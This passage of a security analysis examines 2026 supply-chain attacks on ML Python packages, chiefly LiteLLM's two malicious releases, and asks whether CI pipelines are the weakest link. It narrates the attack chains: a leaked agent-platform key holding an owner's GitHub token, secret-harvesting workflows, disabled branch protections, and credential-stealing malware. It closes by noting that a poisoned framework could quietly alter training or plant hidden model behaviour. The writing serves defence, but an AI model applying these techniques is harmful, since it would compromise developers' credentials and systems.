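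Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and recorded the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the 40 minutes had already passed.

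Much of the damage depended on how people installed LiteLLM. PyPI compared the downloads during the attack with the usual rate and estimated that 40–50% of installations took whichever version was newest. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version pin that would have excluded the malicious versions.

The malware used a file that Python reads every time it starts, so it ran even if a program did not import LiteLLM. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that people discovered it only because a bug in its code crashed a machine. Without that bug, the malware might have collected passwords for days.

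Later estimates of the damage are much larger but less certain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations and in hundreds of thousands of CI pipelines. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* notes that CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure, which does not prove that attackers broke into any particular organisation.

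LiteLLM pinned its GitHub Actions steps and started to separate tests, security scans and publishing. It also replaced the affected credentials, deleted roughly 6,000 open branches and began using zizmor. PyPI reports that the project also adopted trusted publishing. These were sensible repairs for the March attack, but LiteLLM published malware again seven months later.

### A leaked key and an obedient release pipeline

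*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The developers soon noticed, overwrote the commit and noted which keys they had to revoke. But they never revoked the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

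The agents needed a GitHub credential to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, when a bot account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. Anyone who got into the agent platform could therefore take control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub also treated the credential as having passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask the attacker to confirm their identity before they made sensitive changes.

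The attacker turned to CI only after that. They created branches in LiteLLM's internal repositories with workflows that collected any secrets available to CI jobs, which gave them the GitHub tokens of two engineers. Stawinski and Khan had stolen PyTorch's bot tokens in a similar way. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, dates these workflows to the same day LiteLLM gives for the break-in, which is useful outside support for the company's account.

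The attacker next tried to make LiteLLM's release repository fetch the package from a malicious source. They first proposed this as an ordinary change but could not get it approved, because only a few people had permission to do so. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Wang believes the attacker tried to get approval first because changing the restrictions leaves conspicuous entries in the audit log.

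LiteLLM's remaining safeguard normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, much as the researchers at PyTorch thought they could have done with two bots.

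The office device might have delayed the attacker, but Wang acknowledges that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. The most valuable precautions would have been revoking the key in May or giving the agents a less powerful token. Both concern access to the organisation, and neither would have required changing the release workflow.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, and users could install the release from PyPI until 13:23. The infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) notes that several general labels, including `latest`, also pointed to the infected images, so people could receive the malware without asking for that version.

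Again, the malware ran whenever Python started. It collected SSH keys, cloud and CI credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the keys LiteLLM stored for AI providers, according to KIberblick, which cites an analysis by the security company SafeDep. LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a server through which all of an organisation's applications reach OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so a single installation may hold keys for all of these providers.

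Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, gives Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads and rounds the time on PyPI to two hours. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials gave access to. The malicious release had been removed more than two hours earlier, but removing it did not cancel the credentials it had copied. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

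LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that its repairs after March had not prevented the October attack. In March, the attackers stole a token and uploaded their files themselves. Short-lived credentials make that harder, but the October attacker controlled the release process and could publish through it. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key. This protects against key theft, but a hijacked pipeline can still sign whatever it builds.

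### Is CI the easiest way in?

For an attacker without credentials, few routes are easier than a flawed workflow. The elementary-data attacker needed only a new GitHub account and one comment. At Ultralytics, the attacker copied much of the method from a published demonstration. Workflow files are public, so attackers can search thousands of projects for the same mistake. In March and April 2026, someone used throwaway accounts to open hundreds of pull requests against projects with risky `pull_request_target` workflows, generating plausible code changes in each project's programming language.

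But the torchtriton attack was easier still, because anyone could register the name on PyPI. The October attack on LiteLLM also began without any technical trick once the attacker found a working key. Leaked keys in public commits are as easy to search for as workflow files.

Some projects' CI is also much easier to attack than others'. In the May 2026 scan of Python projects, only ten repositories had the most dangerous combination of flaws. At a project with careful workflows, a reused password or a forgotten key would be an easier way in for an outsider. CI is sometimes the easiest way in, but the cases do not show that this is true of ML software in general.

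### Is it the most common cause?

CI is clearly not the main way malware gets onto PyPI. According to PyPI, most malware arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. An attacker who creates a new package doesn't have to break into anyone's CI.

Attacks on established packages are a fairer test of whether CI is the weakest link. PyPI says attackers compromise these packages either by exploiting insecure repositories, release workflows or logins, or by stealing keys from developers who installed an earlier malicious release. It does not say which route is more common.

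The ML cases do not settle the question either. There are eight, counting the five in the table plus Ultralytics, mistralai and guardrails-ai. Ultralytics is the only case in which the attacker demonstrably started in the project's own CI. The March attack on LiteLLM and the attack on mistralai began in another project's workflow. Torchtriton and the October attack on LiteLLM began without CI, and the first step is unclear in the other three. CI was therefore the known starting point in one of the eight cases, or three if other projects' workflows count.

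This uncertainty also affects the objection that stolen credentials usually come first. The objection holds for LiteLLM in October. In March, however, attackers used a token stolen through Trivy's CI to alter a scanner. LiteLLM's CI ran that scanner, and LiteLLM's PyPI token was stolen from there. An investigator could correctly call the March case a stolen credential or a workflow flaw, depending on whether they looked only at PyPI's records or traced the theft back to Trivy.

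PyPI describes these thefts as a cycle in which malware steals one developer's keys and the attackers use them to infect the next package. A series of such thefts can pass through both laptops and CI machines. The longer the series gets, the less knowing how it began helps to identify what would have protected a particular project. For example, LiteLLM could not have fixed Trivy's workflow, but it could have kept its release credentials away from the scanner.

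The eight cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Attacks become public when the package is popular, the malware is easy to notice or the victim publishes a thorough account. Many of the accounts come from companies that sell protection for CI or software packages, and these companies have good reason to study attacks that their products might stop. CI attacks are also easier for outsiders to study, because public workflow files give them more to examine than an employee's stolen password does.

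Attacks through CI could also be undercounted. Cache poisoning may leave very little evidence, and a project that finds a malicious release may blame a stolen token because it cannot tell how the code got in. The published cases show that attacks through CI happen repeatedly, but do not provide a reliable estimate of their share of all attacks.

### Where a breach does the most harm

The strongest argument that CI is the weakest link is what it lets an attacker do after getting in. The October attacker gained control of LiteLLM's repositories through its agent platform, but the malware reached people's computers only because the release pipeline published the attacker's code as an official version. Pipelines also tend to hold credentials for several systems, as LiteLLM's did in March with its tokens for PyPI and Docker.

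An attacker with a token that PyPI accepts can cause the same harm without using the project's CI pipeline. The last two malicious Ultralytics releases and the March versions of LiteLLM reached users this way. The main danger is therefore that an attacker gains the right to publish, wherever a project keeps it. Trusted publishing ties that right more closely to CI, so calling CI the weakest link becomes more accurate as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

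An organisation owner's account can be more dangerous than the pipeline, because the owner can change the pipeline's rules. At LiteLLM, the restrictions on the release repository worked until the attacker used the owner's token to remove them. Securing only the workflows would not prevent this kind of attack.

These weaknesses are not specific to ML. The elementary-data attacker exploited the same kind of flaw as the Ultralytics attacker, and the attack on TanStack hit libraries that have nothing to do with neural networks. ML projects do have some extra exposure through their self-hosted GPU machines, and tools such as LiteLLM attract thieves because they hold keys to expensive models. But ML projects use the same workflows, tokens and package stores as other software, and there is no good evidence that they secure these worse than comparable projects do.

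The harm depends at least as much on which package is compromised. PyTorch is a core framework that other libraries, including Ultralytics and lightning, need to run, so a malicious PyTorch release could also reach their users. A malicious Ultralytics release does not affect someone who uses only PyTorch. A framework also runs inside the training job.

A library higher up can still be the better target for a thief. LiteLLM does not train models, but it may hold the keys to every AI service a company pays for. An attacker looking for quick money might want those keys more than access to a training job. That may have been the October attacker's motive, since Wang found that they focused on keys for AI services while searching the company's internal systems.

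So far, attacks on more important packages have not consistently done more harm. No malicious PyTorch release is known to have come from the runner flaw, although PyTorch is the most widely used package in these cases. The malicious Ultralytics releases mostly delivered a cryptocurrency miner. LiteLLM's users stood to lose more, because both attacks on it tried to steal credentials.

### What has reached AI developers

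The best-documented harm to a leading AI developer came from the TanStack worm. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update.

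OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered its software. This is the company's own assessment, though it hired outside investigators. OpenAI had already begun rolling out settings that delay the installation of newly published packages, but the two devices did not have them yet.

OpenAI had sped up the rollout of those settings after an earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices* (2026) reports that one of the company's GitHub Actions workflows had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, which led OpenAI to replace its Mac signing certificates in mid-April. If that account is right, a poisoned package got into OpenAI's own CI, though the incident involved app signing rather than model training.

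The March attack on LiteLLM came closer to model training because it affected Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack.

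What the attackers took from Mercor is less certain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

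The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations. If the claims are true, outsiders may have learned how leading developers train their models. That would be a serious loss, but stealing a supplier's files does not give anyone control of a training run.

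In none of these cases is an attacker known to have broken into the machines a leading developer uses to train its models, or to have stolen or altered a model. This lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because a company may not notice such an intrusion or may choose not to announce it. The March malware could have stayed hidden for longer if it had not crashed a computer.

A poisoned PyTorch release could reach much further than the attacks so far. Every process in a PyTorch training job imports the framework, often on many machines at once, and malicious code in it would run with the job's permissions. It could read the training code, the data and the saved copies of the model, along with any keys the job uses to reach storage. It could also alter the calculations to make a model slightly worse or make it behave differently in rare situations, which would be much harder to notice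 than a cryptocurrency miner that keeps a processor at full speed.

Several ordinary precautions would hinder such an attack. A developer that pins its PyTorch version would not receive a new release until someone chose to upgrade. One that builds PyTorch from source would avoid a package altered during PyTorch's own build, though not malicious code merged into the main branch. Malicious code on training machines without internet access could not easily send out a stolen model, but it could still alter the training itself.
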